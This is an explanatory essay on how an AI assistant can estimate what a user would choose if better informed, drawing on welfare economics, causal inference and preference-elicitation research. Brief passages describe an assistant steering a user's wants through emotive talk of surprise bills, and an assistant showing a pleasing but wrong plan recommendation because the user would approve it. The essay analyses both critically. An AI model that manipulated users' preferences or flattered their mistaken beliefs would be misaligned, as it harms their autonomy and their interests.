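# How an AI can estimate what a user would choose if informed

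## What is a counterfactual informed choice, and why is it not observed?

A counterfactual informed choice is the choice a person would make if they understood a given body of relevant information. It is counterfactual because the person actually chose without that information. Economists and moral philosophers have long used the idea to say what is good for people who sometimes want the wrong thing by mistake. It now matters in practice for AI assistants because people ask them for things based on false or incomplete beliefs.

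In October 2026, the American insurance broker eHealth surveyed more than 1,000 people and found that 48% of Americans had used an AI tool to review health plans (Casolo, 2026, *Almost half of Americans use AI to review health plans*). Suppose one such user asks an assistant for "the cheapest" of two plans. Plan A costs $100 a month and has a $6,000 deductible, the amount the user must pay for their own care in a year before the insurer pays anything. Plan B costs $220 a month and has a $500 deductible. Each plan pays everything above its deductible. The user looks at the monthly price and wants A.

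The user does not know that their medicine will cost $4,000 this year. On plan A they would pay $1,200 in premiums and the full $4,000 for the medicine, a total of $5,200. On plan B they would pay $2,640 in premiums and $500 towards the medicine, a total of $3,140. Plan A is cheaper only if the user's care for the year costs less than $1,940.

| Medical costs in the year | Total on plan A | Total on plan B |
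|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,200 | $2,640 |
| $1,940 | $3,140 | $3,140 |
| $4,000 | $5,200 | $3,140 |
| $6,000 or more | $7,200 | $3,140 |

The user's actual choice, made with their current beliefs, is A. Their informed choice is presumably B, but this is a guess because nobody has seen this user choose while knowing about the $4,000.

Let C(I) be the choice a person would make given information I. If I₀ is what the user believes now, then C(I₀) = A, which the assistant can read from the request. If I₁ is those same beliefs plus the cost of the medicine, then C(I₁) is the informed choice, which the assistant needs but does not observe.

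### Harsanyi's two kinds of preference

The economist John Harsanyi gave an influential version of this contrast in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1982), separating a person's manifest preferences, which show in their behaviour, from their true preferences. Manifest preferences may rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotion. True preferences are the ones the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a fit state of mind to choose.

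Harsanyi held that the final test of what is good for someone can only be that person's own wants, a principle he called preference autonomy. He also thought it absurd that we should owe people as much help with their unreasonable wants as with their reasonable ones. Distinguishing a person's mistaken preferences from the same person's better-informed ones let him keep both views, because he could set aside the mistaken preferences without appealing to an outside standard.

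Ten years later, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), Harsanyi wrote of "informed" rather than "true" preferences and gave a medical example. Ron has pneumonia. Medication A is the best treatment, but his actual preference is for B because he wrongly believes B is best, when it would do almost nothing. His informed preference is for A, which he would want if he knew the medical facts. Harsanyi noted that informed preferences, unlike actual ones, are not directly observable and are "theoretical constructs". This is a bigger problem for an assistant that must soon recommend a plan than for a theory of welfare.

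### Informed of what, and how?

C(I) is undefined until someone specifies I. "All relevant information" leaves I unspecified, because the relevant facts might include the price of the medicine, whether the user's doctor accepts each plan, whether the manufacturer offers a discount and how likely the user is to change jobs in June. Each selection of facts gives a different I and possibly a different choice.

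Philosophers of economics disagree about how demanding the standard should be. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes informed preferences, which people can form from accurate information and considered judgement, from ideal preferences, which they would have with complete information and unlimited powers of thought. Harsanyi's true preferences are ideal by this definition. Fumagalli defends the informed kind and accepts that the amount of information required may vary with the person and the choice. Critics reply that deciding how much information is enough is itself a value judgement, and some doubt that a fully informed choice is well defined. An assistant should work with informed preferences, because a real user could form them.

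Definitions also differ on whether an informed person knows how each option would turn out. Political scientists have used "fully informed" preferences to say when voters' opinions run against their interests. *The Impact of Information Effects* (Althaus, 2003) quotes a definition by Jane Mansbridge that includes the knowledge people would have in retrospect, after living out the consequences of each option. Under the weaker standard in Harsanyi's 1992 paper, being well informed about the future means having a list of likely scenarios with a reasonable probability for each, since nobody can predict what will happen.

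These two standards can give different answers. If the user instead has a 30% chance of needing the $4,000 medicine and otherwise needs no care, the expected cost of plan A is $1,200 plus 30% of $4,000, or $2,400. The expected cost of plan B is $2,640 plus 30% of $500, or $2,790. A user who knows the odds and wants the lowest expected cost takes A, because B has the lower expected cost only when the chance is above about 41%. If the illness then comes, the user with hindsight would have taken B. Both are informed choices, but an assistant that had recommended A would have matched only the first.

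The choice may also depend on how the information reaches the person. An assistant could show the user two yearly totals side by side, or it could mention the price of the medicine somewhere in a long summary and leave the user to work out how a deductible affects it. Both include the same fact, but the user might well choose B after the first and A after the second. A tired user with five minutes may also choose differently from one who has a whole evening and a sister who works in insurance.

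So C(I) is shorthand for a choice under conditions that someone has already fixed: the content of the information, its presentation, and the time and help available. For this user, a usable target would be the plan they would pick if they saw the yearly total for each plan, including medicine, and had half an hour to think and someone to answer questions. This is much less ambitious than Harsanyi's true preferences, but it is definite enough for an estimate of it to be wrong.

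### Beliefs and wants

The user's beliefs have a gap because they don't know about the $4,000. Learning about medicine prices is not supposed to change their wish to spend as little as possible. Harsanyi drew roughly this distinction between beliefs and wants. A reasoned preference rests on factual assumptions about each option's features and on the person's attitudes, which determine how much each feature matters to them. An informed choice is the one the person would make if their assumptions were corrected and their attitudes stayed the same.

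The same fact can therefore lead two users to different choices. A user who meant "least money over the year" will switch to B. Another may have meant "smallest monthly commitment" and may stay with A even knowing that it will cost $2,060 more by December. This preference is unusual, but no fact about the medicine refutes it, and an assistant that recorded B as this user's informed choice would be replacing the user's preference with its own.

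One way to find the difference is to ask the user a conditional question, such as "If your medicine were going to cost $4,000, which plan would you take?" *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) says such questions improve on ordinary user feedback, but only partly, because the user's existing beliefs can still distort the answer.

The harder cases are those in which the conversation changes what the user wants. Suppose the assistant never mentions a price, but talks at length about families ruined by surprise bills until the user values certainty above everything and picks B. In a year without medical costs, that choice leaves the user $1,440 worse off. The user has changed their mind without having any false belief corrected. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if people form some of their preferences while talking to an AI, a system judged only by whether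 it satisfies expressed preferences can do well by shaping what people come to want. Counting satisfied users would not reveal whether the system had done this.

The line between learning a fact and acquiring a new want is not always clear. In one of Harsanyi's examples, an engineering student takes up mathematics as a tool and comes to love it for its own sake. The student probably both learned something about mathematics and acquired a new want. Information that a person can get only through experience tends to have both effects. The price of a medicine is an easy case, which makes it a useful example, but other cases may be harder.

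AI developers already ask their models to make judgements of this sort. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes a user's immediate desires from their final goals, and accepts a user's reliance on the model where the person "would endorse" it "on reflection". It also warns against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tells the model to ask when a request is truly ambiguous. In the health plan example, considering the user's final goals points towards comparing yearly totals, but the model should also bear in mind that the user might have meant the monthly price.

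### Armstrong's short hypotheticals

The essay *One-step hypothetical preferences*, by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, proposes a target much closer to an actual person than Harsanyi's ideal chooser is. Armstrong starts by observing that people have very few of their preferences in mind at any moment. Someone absorbed in writing an email is not thinking about their taste in music or their political views, though a question would bring either to mind at once.

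A hypothetical, in Armstrong's sense, is a short intervention that would lead a person to call up a mental model of some matter and judge one state of affairs better than another, even if they say nothing aloud. The intervention could be a friend's question, an email, or something striking on a television in the background. Pairing every short intervention that could happen to a person over, say, a week with the judgement it would produce gives an enormous map from interventions to judgements. Nobody could ever run more than a tiny fraction of these interventions, so Armstrong has the AI estimate the map.

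Each intervention has to be short and the first in its period, because a long series would let the AI alter the person's values when it is supposed to be reading them. "One-step" hypotheticals go slightly further than everyday questions because they present the person with a new problem, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. The answer should still be what this person would think on first meeting the problem, not what a cleverer version of them would think.

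The proposal fits cases like "Your medicine will cost $4,000 this year; which plan do you want?", which is very nearly a one-step hypothetical. It fits less well when understanding takes time. If the user had to learn how insurance works from the beginning, for example, the limit on length would rule out a week of patient teaching. Keeping the intervention short protects the person's values but also limits how informed they can become, and some trade-off of this kind seems unavoidable.

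Armstrong also expects the map to contain contradictions, since people answer differently depending on how a question is worded, when they are asked and by whom. When a reader asked whether the hypotheticals would reveal hidden preferences or just force people to make something up, Armstrong answered that they would do both to some extent, and that the pattern of contradictions would be informative.

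### What exactly goes unseen

There is an obvious objection to all this. Why not just tell the user about the $4,000 and see what they do?

Often that is the right thing to do, and once the assistant has done it, C(I₁) is an observed choice like any other. But the assistant has seen only the choice that follows one piece of information in one wording, not the choices that would have followed other information or other wordings. It has not seen the fully informed choice either, because no conversation can teach a person everything relevant. It also can no longer find out what the user would choose today without knowing about the medicine, because it can't make the user forget what it told them.

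*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls the general form of this difficulty the fundamental problem of causal inference. A person u responds with Yₜ(u) after a treatment and with Y꜀(u) without it. The effect of the treatment on that person is Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u), but nobody can observe both terms for the same person at the same time. Here the treatment is the information, and the two terms are C(I₁) and C(I₀).

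Holland concluded that causal effects can be found, but only with assumptions, which usually no one can test. For example, we can observe the same person first without the treatment and then with it. This works if the untreated response would have stayed the same over time (Holland's "temporal stability") and if the first measurement does not alter the second ("causal transience"). Flicking a light switch off and on meets both conditions. Asking a user to choose, telling them about the medicine and asking again may roughly meet them, though a user who has just said "A" may feel some pull to stick with it. The reverse order fails because the user still knows about the $4,000 when asked the second time.

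Another route is to find two people so alike that one can stand in for the other. A third is to estimate the average effect over many people by randomly choosing who receives the information. Holland warned that if effects vary a great deal from person to person, even a carefully estimated average may be irrelevant to a particular person, and an assistant is nearly always dealing with a particular person.

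The data that developers use to train language models on human preferences have the same gap. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat each pair of responses shown to a human rater as a treatment. The rater has a potential verdict on every pair that could have come up, but the data contain only the verdicts on pairs that did. Estimating the rest from the observed verdicts requires, among other things, that no hidden trait influences both what people see and what they like. In their example, this condition fails when medical experts and lay people write their own prompts, because the experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and also happen to like jargon. Similarly, people who already know what their medicine will cost are likely to be sicker than people who don't, so their choice of insurance plan B is, by itself, weak evidence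 of what a healthy user would do with better information.

### Retest consistency

Temporal stability is an assumption about people, and researchers can check how closely it holds. They ask the same people the same questions again after some time, without telling them anything in between. The share of answers that match is the retest consistency.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 US adults the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and asked them again two weeks later. People gave the same answer only 79.5% of the time. Guessing the sample's most common answer to each question for everyone would have been right 59.3% of the time.

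About one answer in five, then, changes with no treatment at all, and this affects how to read any change that follows a treatment. Imagine 100 users who chose plan A. An assistant tells them all about a coming medical cost and 60 move to B. If 20 of them would have moved on a second asking anyway, the information accounts for a net shift of 40, and nothing in the data shows which users those were. (Choices between plans may well be steadier than survey answers, or less steady; the 20 is only for illustration.)

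Retest consistency also gives a benchmark for predictions, since it would be odd to demand that an AI match a person's answers far better than the person does. But a predictor can exceed this benchmark. Suppose a user would pick A nine times in ten, independently each time. Two of their answers agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while a predictor that always predicts A is right 90% of the time. For a user like this, C(I) is better treated as a probability than as a single plan.

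There are four kinds of methods for estimating this unobserved choice. An assistant can ask users about their circumstances, their aims, or what they would choose if one of their beliefs proved false. Researchers or the assistant can give people the information and observe how their choices change. An AI can infer what the user wants from the user's past choices or from those of better-informed people who are otherwise similar, which is much like how political scientists estimate informed votes. Finally, a language model can simulate the person taking in the information and thinking it over, and the simulated person's final choice is the estimate.

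## What can an AI learn by asking the user questions?

An assistant that is unsure which plan a user would choose if informed can ask about the user's circumstances, their goals, the trade-offs they would accept, or what they would do in a hypothetical case. Each kind of question addresses a different part of the informed choice.

The assistant can ask about the user's circumstances, with questions such as "Do you take any regular medicine?" The user in the health plan example may know the name of their medicine but not its price, which the assistant can look up. Together they can work out that the user faces a $4,000 cost, which neither of them knew at the start. The user's answer helps settle what belongs in I₁, the information behind the informed choice, but it doesn't show anything about what the user wants.

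An assistant can ask about goals to learn the attitudes that should stay fixed while the user's beliefs improve. For example, it can ask, "By cheapest, do you mean the smallest monthly payment or the least money over the year?" If the user says "least money over the year", the assistant can use the price of the medicine to calculate that B is cheapest, even though the user has never considered B.

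Goals often conflict, so the assistant needs to know how much of one the user would give up for another. Plan B costs $120 a month more than plan A but lowers the most the user could owe for care from $6,000 to $500. Two users may both want low monthly payments and no large unexpected bills. If one would pay up to $150 a month for the extra protection and the other only $50, their informed choices probably differ. Few people know this figure for themselves, so researchers usually ask them to choose between two hypothetical options and infer the figure from their answers.

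An assistant can ask directly for the informed choice with a hypothetical question, such as "If your bills were $4,000, would you still want plan A?" The user combines the fact with their own wants, so the assistant doesn't need to know how they weigh things. But the user's other beliefs can still distort the answer. Someone who wrongly thinks plan A pays most of the cost of medicine from the first dollar will still say yes.

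### The value of a question

An assistant can't ask everything, so it needs a way to decide which questions to ask. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) starts from an old idea in decision theory, that a question's value depends on how much its answer could improve the decision. Here, that value is the increase in the chance that the assistant's recommendation matches what the user would choose if informed, minus a penalty for asking.

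Suppose the assistant knows only that a user wants the cheaper plan. Based on similar users, it estimates a 60% chance that this user would choose B if informed. It can recommend B straight away, or first ask whether the user could pay a $4,000 bill.

| Answer | Share of users | Chance that B is the informed choice | Best recommendation | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50% | 30% | A | 70% |
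| No | 50% | 90% | B | 90% |

Averaged over the two answers, the assistant now expects to be right 80% of the time. In general, if a stands for an answer and x for a plan,

value of a question = Σₐ P(a) × maxₓ P(x | a) − maxₓ P(x) − cost of asking

which here is (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9) − 0.6 − cost, or 20 percentage points minus the cost.

A question can tell an assistant something about the user without improving its recommendation. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the user would choose option B if informed. The assistant asks a question with two equally likely answers, one of which raises that chance to 65% while the other lowers it to 55%. It recommends B either way, so it is still right 60% of the time.

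To decide whether a question is worth asking, the assistant has to put the expected gain and the user's effort in the same units. If the wrong health plan costs a user about $2,000, then raising the chance of the right choice by 20 percentage points is worth about $400, and almost nobody would mind answering one question for that. If the choice is between two films and a bad evening is as bad for the user as losing $5, the same 20 points are worth $1, and the user may prefer that the assistant just pick one. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to language-model agents, which weigh the expected gain from asking against the mental effort it demands of the user. The common alternative is a fixed threshold, such as asking whenever the agent is less than 70% sure, which ignores how much more is at stake in a medical diagnosis than in a choice of film.

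The calculation depends on probabilities that the assistant has guessed. Suppose it estimates that B is the informed choice of 30% of users who could pay the bill, but the true figure is 50%. Then recommending B to everyone would be right 70% of the time. Asking first, and recommending A to everyone who says yes, would also be right 70% of the time, so asking would not make the recommendations more accurate. An assistant would have trouble discovering this mistake, because it rarely sees anyone's informed choice.

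### GATE and OPEN

Researchers working on language models that ask questions first studied how a user can convey their tastes to a model without writing them all down, a slightly different problem from estimating what the user would choose if informed. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, proposed generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which the model interviews the user. They judged methods by a weighted sum of the user's effort and the model's disagreement with the user's decisions, with a lower sum being better. This is close to the calculation above.

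Li and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 interview participants for five minutes each. GPT-4 wrote each question based on a description of the domain and the conversation so far. In one version the questions were open-ended, in another they were yes-or-no questions, and in a third GPT-4 invented specific cases for the participant to judge. After the interview, the participant judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 used the transcript to estimate the probability that the participant would say yes to each. The researchers scored each method by how much the interview raised the probability that GPT-4 gave to the participant's real answers.

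The 388 participants worked on one of three tasks: which online articles they wanted to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of characters look like valid email addresses. The main baseline was a paragraph in which participants described their preferences unaided. GATE's interviews beat these paragraphs in 6 of 10 settings on the final score, and in 7 of 10 on a score that also took speed into account. The yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs on every task, although the bread experiment was too small to establish the difference. Participants found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less.

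One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu" when shown it. They had presumably not thought of universities when they wrote the rule. An assistant's question about a concrete case may likewise bring out a judgement that the user's own summary missed.

Even so, GATE estimates what users actually choose, rather than what they would choose if informed. The participants judged the new cases a few minutes after the interview, knowing roughly what they had known before it. Li and colleagues also compared the judgements of people GPT-4 had interviewed with those of people who had written a paragraph, and found no sign that the interviews had changed people's judgements. It is reassuring that the interviews didn't seem to sway people, at least on average, but the result also suggests that nobody became much better informed.

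GPT-4 chose its questions in GATE by following an instruction to ask something informative, without calculating anything. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, added the calculation. Their system, OPEN, works as follows on news articles:

1. A language model lists ten features that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance.
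2. The system represents the reader's tastes as a list of weights θ, one per feature, and starts with a broad probability distribution over possible weights.
3. It considers questions that compare two options with two features each, and picks the one with the highest expected information gain, meaning the largest expected drop in its uncertainty about θ.
4. The language model turns this comparison into an ordinary question with two sample articles.
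5. The system updates its distribution over θ from the answer and returns to step 3.

OPEN uses a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, to predict choices from the weights. If θ lists the reader's weights and φ(a) lists the features of article a, then a's score is θ·φ(a). The probability that the reader prefers a to b is σ(θ·φ(a) − θ·φ(b)), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as a's score rises further above b's.

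About 40 people took part in each version of the experiment. They answered questions for five minutes and then chose one article from each of 15 pairs from *The New York Times*. OPEN improved its predictions more, and sooner, than versions in which a language model chose the questions or made the predictions. Results were much worse without the conversational wording, when participants had to interpret the raw lists of features themselves, and one participant reported being "thoroughly confused".

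Handa and colleagues also asked participants to rank the ten features by importance. These rankings predicted their choices poorly, while the weights OPEN had inferred from their answers did better. A ranking leaves out how much more one thing matters than another. A health plan user could truthfully rank low monthly payments above protection from large bills and still take B, because $120 a month is little to give up for protection from a $6,000 bill.

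An answer can reduce uncertainty without changing the recommendation, so information gain doesn't fully measure a question's value to an assistant. The question about the $4,000 bill reduces uncertainty about the informed choice by 0.30 bits on average. The question that moved B's chance only to 55% or 65% reduces it by less than 0.01 bits, and neither answer changes the recommendation. Both measures rank the question about the bill higher here, but a system that uses only information gain to choose questions may keep asking after the answers can no longer change what it recommends.

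The same idea can reduce the number of questions needed when there are few options. In *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023) had GPT-4 propose eight yes-or-no questions at a time, then asked the one expected to leave the least uncertainty about which of ten products a shopper wanted. Over 150 shopping tasks, three questions chosen this way did better than four chosen by GPT-4 alone. However, GPT-4 also played the shoppers, and its instructions named the product each shopper wanted.

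### Training a model to ask

Later work trains the model that asks the questions instead of only prompting it. Training requires a great many conversations, and all three systems described here use language models to simulate the users.

Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, adapted a method from image generators, which learn to restore deliberately spoiled pictures. A language model first wrote complete profiles of film viewers from their ratings in MovieLens, a public dataset. A larger model sorted each profile from general tastes to specific ones and wrote a question for each item. The researchers then removed the items one at a time, starting with the most specific, until the profile was empty. Each removal produced a training example that paired the incomplete profile with the question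 that would recover the missing item. By learning to reverse the removals, a model learns to ask about genres before favourite directors.

In the test, the trained model, a version of Google's Gemma with 7 billion parameters, asked a simulated viewer up to ten questions and assembled a profile, which was then compared with the original. Training raised the ROUGE score from 0.40 to 0.68 and the BLEU score from 0.28 to 0.49. Both scores measure overlap in wording on a scale from 0 to 1. The model had clearly learned to ask about what was in the profile. But the profile doesn't include things the viewer would enjoy but has never heard of, so this training doesn't teach a model to look for them.

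*TO-GATE* (Dou and Liu, 2025) trains a model to ask questions, and scores each conversation by how probable it makes a response that suits the user. GPT-4 writes this "gold" response after reading a task and a full description of an invented user. The questioner sees only the task. For up to three rounds, it interviews a model that plays the user, and then it responds. For each pairing of task and user, TO-GATE generates ten conversations and keeps the ones that make the gold response most and least probable. An earlier method, STaR-GATE, trained only on the best conversations. TO-GATE trains on these first and then on the contrast between the best and worst, so the questioner also learns which questions don't help.

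With GPT-4 as the judge, TO-GATE's responses beat those of the untrained model 83.15% of the time, compared with 73.83% for STaR-GATE's. TO-GATE won 89.90% of comparisons when the judge read its response first and 76.33% when the judge read it second, so Dou and Liu averaged the two. The test covered ten invented users and 50 tasks, and language models simulated the users, generated the gold responses and judged the results.

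A questioner could match the gold response perfectly and still leave all of the user's false beliefs in place. The gold response is a little like an informed choice, because GPT-4 writes it knowing everything relevant about the user, including things the questioner has yet to learn. But the health plan user has a different problem, because they don't know something about the world.

In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (October 2026), Zeng, Das and colleagues train an assistant to predict what the user will say. At each turn, the assistant may ask a question, write a draft or submit its last draft as final. When it writes a draft, it also predicts the user's reply. If the predicted reply is a complaint, the assistant revises the draft up to three times before showing the user anything.

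To learn to predict, the assistant needs data on how the user would have replied to the drafts it discarded. Real users never see those drafts, so Zeng and colleagues ask the simulated user afterwards how it would have replied to each one, and train the assistant on these counterfactual replies. This is easy with a simulated user because the researchers can return it to an earlier point in the conversation as often as they like, which they can't do with a person.

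The assistant was a small open model, Qwen3-8B, and a larger model of the same family played the user. On competition mathematics, the assistant solved 79.6% of problems, compared with 74.1% for the same model after ordinary reinforcement learning. Its programs passed 51.1% of software tests, up from 48.9%, and its documents scored 19.1 out of 100 for overlap with reference documents, up from 17.9. When the researchers kept the drafting and revising but removed the training in prediction, the scores fell to 77.8%, 47.0% and 18.0. Predicting replies also reduced the number of messages the user wrote, by 8% on coding and 17% on writing.

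The trained assistant asked no questions in mathematics and hardly any in coding, but a third of its actions in writing tasks were questions. Its scores fell when Zeng and colleagues pushed it to keep asking in all three. This fits the calculation of a question's value, since a mathematics problem is fully stated, while a request for a document leaves out most of what the user wants.

Predicting the user's actual reply, though, doesn't tell the assistant what they would choose if informed. If it drafts "Take plan A, the cheapest at $100 a month", the user will be pleased because the draft agrees with what they already believe. The assistant would correctly predict this and show the draft. To serve the informed choice, it would need to predict how the user would reply if they had seen the yearly totals.

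### Simulated users are too well informed

A simulated user is convenient to question because it is given the answers. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) gives its simulated user the intended meaning of the original question and the relevant background, and instructs it to answer in one sentence from these alone. If the background doesn't contain the answer, the simulated user replies that the question is irrelevant. But a real user may be unable to answer a highly relevant question, such as what their medicine will cost.

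Simulated users also respond differently from real users when an assistant challenges them. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real users' replies with simulators' replies at the same point in a conversation, just after an assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user said. Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. One simulator built on a GPT model pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

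That simulator's responses depended on whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, it disputed 21% of correct positions and 49% of incorrect ones, while real users disputed 19% and 24%. The simulator often behaved as if it already knew the facts, and real users mostly did not. Another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude responded to challenges and endorsements much as real users did, so Huang recommends measuring this for each simulator.

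Other comparisons support this. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) reports that simulated users are more easily satisfied than real ones, which may make the chatbots being tested look better than they are. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users used polite expressions in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for people. The gains from training are probably partly real, but I expect some of them to disappear with users who are vague, impatient or mistaken.

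Asking questions can also make real people less careful about checking the answer. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions with an assistant that either did or did not ask clarifying questions first. Some of the assistant's answers broke a condition that the person had explicitly set. People who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged. They missed more errors in the parts of the decision that the questions had covered. If an assistant asks carefully about a user's medicine and then gets the deductible wrong, the user may be less likely to notice than if it had asked nothing.

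### Answers from present beliefs

An AI can supply a missing fact in a hypothetical question, but people are poor judges of how a fact affects them. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) examined a common type of survey question, which asks whether a piece of information makes someone more or less supportive of a policy. They found that people often report how much they support the policy instead of how much their support has changed. Similarly, someone who dislikes a politician and would never have voted for them may say that a scandal made them less likely to do so.

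Graham and Coppock recommend asking people what their attitude would have been if they had not known the information, and comparing the answer with their current attitude. When people are instead asked how the information changed their attitude, they get the direction of the effect wrong far more often. *Errata*, a later note of corrections, does not change this main finding.

The wording of a question can change the result a great deal. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* describes a test about a new COVID variant. When asked directly whether the variant had changed their level of concern, 43% of people reported no effect. With the counterfactual wording, 73% reported no effect.

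An assistant should ask "Which plan would you take if your medicine cost $4,000?" rather than "Would a $4,000 cost make you more likely to take B?", because users who dislike B may just repeat that in answer to the second question. The evidence for the first wording is indirect, since Graham and Coppock asked informed people to imagine not knowing something, and the assistant would be asking uninformed people to imagine knowing it. That may well be harder, because users have to foresee a reaction they have never had.

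### Asking the same people again

Even a sincere answer to a well-worded question may not last. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people which of two kidney patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, expected years of life gained, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features reordered each time so that people would not recognise the repeats.

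Of the 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. When they saw the same comparison repeatedly, their answers differed from their own usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. Their answers were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly split.

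Retest consistency measures how often two answers match, so someone who gives their usual answer 80% of the time, independently each time, has a retest consistency of only 68%. The participants received no new information between sessions.

Some of the change was more than random slips. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and found that models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less. They then divided people by how steady their answers and their models were:

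- The 147 people who were steady on both counts came to rely more on the feature they cared about most. So did another 49, whose answers were steady but whose models shifted.
- A group of 55 gave unsteady answers while weighing the features in much the same way throughout.
- The remaining 153 were unsteady on both counts and kept changing how much each feature mattered.

This last group was also the hardest to predict. Neural networks trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the steadiest group. With a language model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points. In three of four tests, predictions for the unsteady group also got worse as more questions separated them from the training data.

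When someone's answers change between sessions, an assistant estimating their informed choice needs to know which session is the better guide. People who came to use fewer features may have been tired, which favours their early answers, or they may have worked out what they cared about, which favours the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot settle this and that researchers also need people's reasons. But the reasons people give may not match their choices. The people with the steadiest answers showed the largest gap between the importance they said they gave each feature and the importance their choices implied, probably because they named more features than they used. Both the changing answers and this mismatch matter if answers to medical dilemmas are to help predict what patients who cannot speak would choose.

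### Putting facts into the question

A defender of asking can reply that much of this happens because the questions give people too little information. Instead of "Would you still want A if your bills were $4,000?", the assistant can ask, "If your medicine costs $4,000, you would pay $5,200 over the year on A and $3,140 on B. Which would you take?" The user then doesn't need to know how a deductible works, and someone who wrongly thought A paid for medicine from the first dollar can see from the totals that it doesn't.

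The experiments with real people partly support the reply. When shown a concrete ".edu" address, the participant made a judgement that their own rule had excluded, and OPEN's participants did far better with ordinary questions and sample articles than with bare lists of features. But neither experiment corrected a false belief about the world, so they don't show how much of the gap the method closes.

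Asking hypothetical questions works best when only one or two facts matter and the assistant already knows which. Five uncertain facts, each either true or false, make 32 hypothetical cases, which is too many to ask a user about. The assistant can use the value calculation to choose among them, but it won't ask about a fact it has never considered, such as a manufacturer's discount on the medicine. And if the assistant knows that the medicine will cost $4,000, it has little reason to ask a hypothetical question. It can tell the user the price and both totals, then ask them to choose again.

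## What happens when people are given the information and choose again?

Telling the user the price of the medicine and asking them to choose again reveals part of their informed choice. Economists do this in experiments. They record each person's first choice, give everyone the same information, check that people understood it, and record a second choice between the same options. This is a within-subject design, because each person chooses both before and after getting the information.

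Some people change their minds for no particular reason, so a randomly chosen control group goes through the same steps with irrelevant information. The average information effect is then

(average change among the informed) − (average change among the controls)

People in the control group need something to read because a pause, a screen of text or an invitation to choose again could each change their choice.

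### The lightbulb experiments

*Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy* (Allcott and Taubinsky, 2015) used this design to test whether Americans bought inefficient lightbulbs because they didn't know what the bulbs cost to run. The main energy-saving bulb at the time was the compact fluorescent lamp (CFL), which uses a quarter of the electricity of an incandescent bulb and lasts about eight times as long. Several governments were banning incandescents, partly on the grounds that informed buyers would not want them.

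In the online experiment, 1,533 people from a nationally representative US panel each received $10 to spend. They chose 15 times between one CFL and a pack of four incandescents. The prices changed with each choice, from one package being free and the other costing $10 to the reverse. After seeing the information screens, they made the same 15 choices again. The computer then picked one of each participant's 30 choices at random, and the participant paid for the package they had chosen and received it by post. Any choice could be the one that counted, so people had a reason to take all of them seriously.

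The switching point shows how much more a person would pay for the CFL than for the incandescents. Someone who takes the CFL when both packages cost $4, but takes the incandescents once they are $1 cheaper, values the CFL at about 50 cents more. The figure is negative for people who prefer incandescents.

The treatment group saw a screen of text with a bar graph and heard an audio recording. These explained that the bulbs and electricity for eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescents and $16 with a CFL. Participants then had to type the difference. 64% typed $40 on the first attempt, and 73% had done so by the second. The computer then showed the rest the answer, but 11% of the treatment group still failed to type it. The control group read about the number of lightbulbs in American buildings and trends in bulb sales.

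The information raised people's willingness to pay for the CFL by $2.30 on average. At equal prices, about 77% of informed people chose the CFL, 12 percentage points more than in the control group. Reactions varied widely, with 36% of informed people raising their valuation by between $1 and $10, while many others barely changed theirs. In the control group, about 90% changed their valuation by $2 or less.

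Allcott and Taubinsky also checked whether people stick with a first choice just because they have made it. They gave a separate group the information without asking for a first choice. This group's choices matched those of the people who had chosen twice, so making a first choice did not seem to keep people from changing their minds.

Nearly a quarter of the informed people still preferred incandescents at equal prices, minutes after learning that the CFL would save them $40 over eight years. An assistant that estimated their informed choice from running costs alone would have recommended the CFL to all of them. Many people disliked CFLs for other reasons, and some may have expected to break or discard theirs long before the eight years were up.

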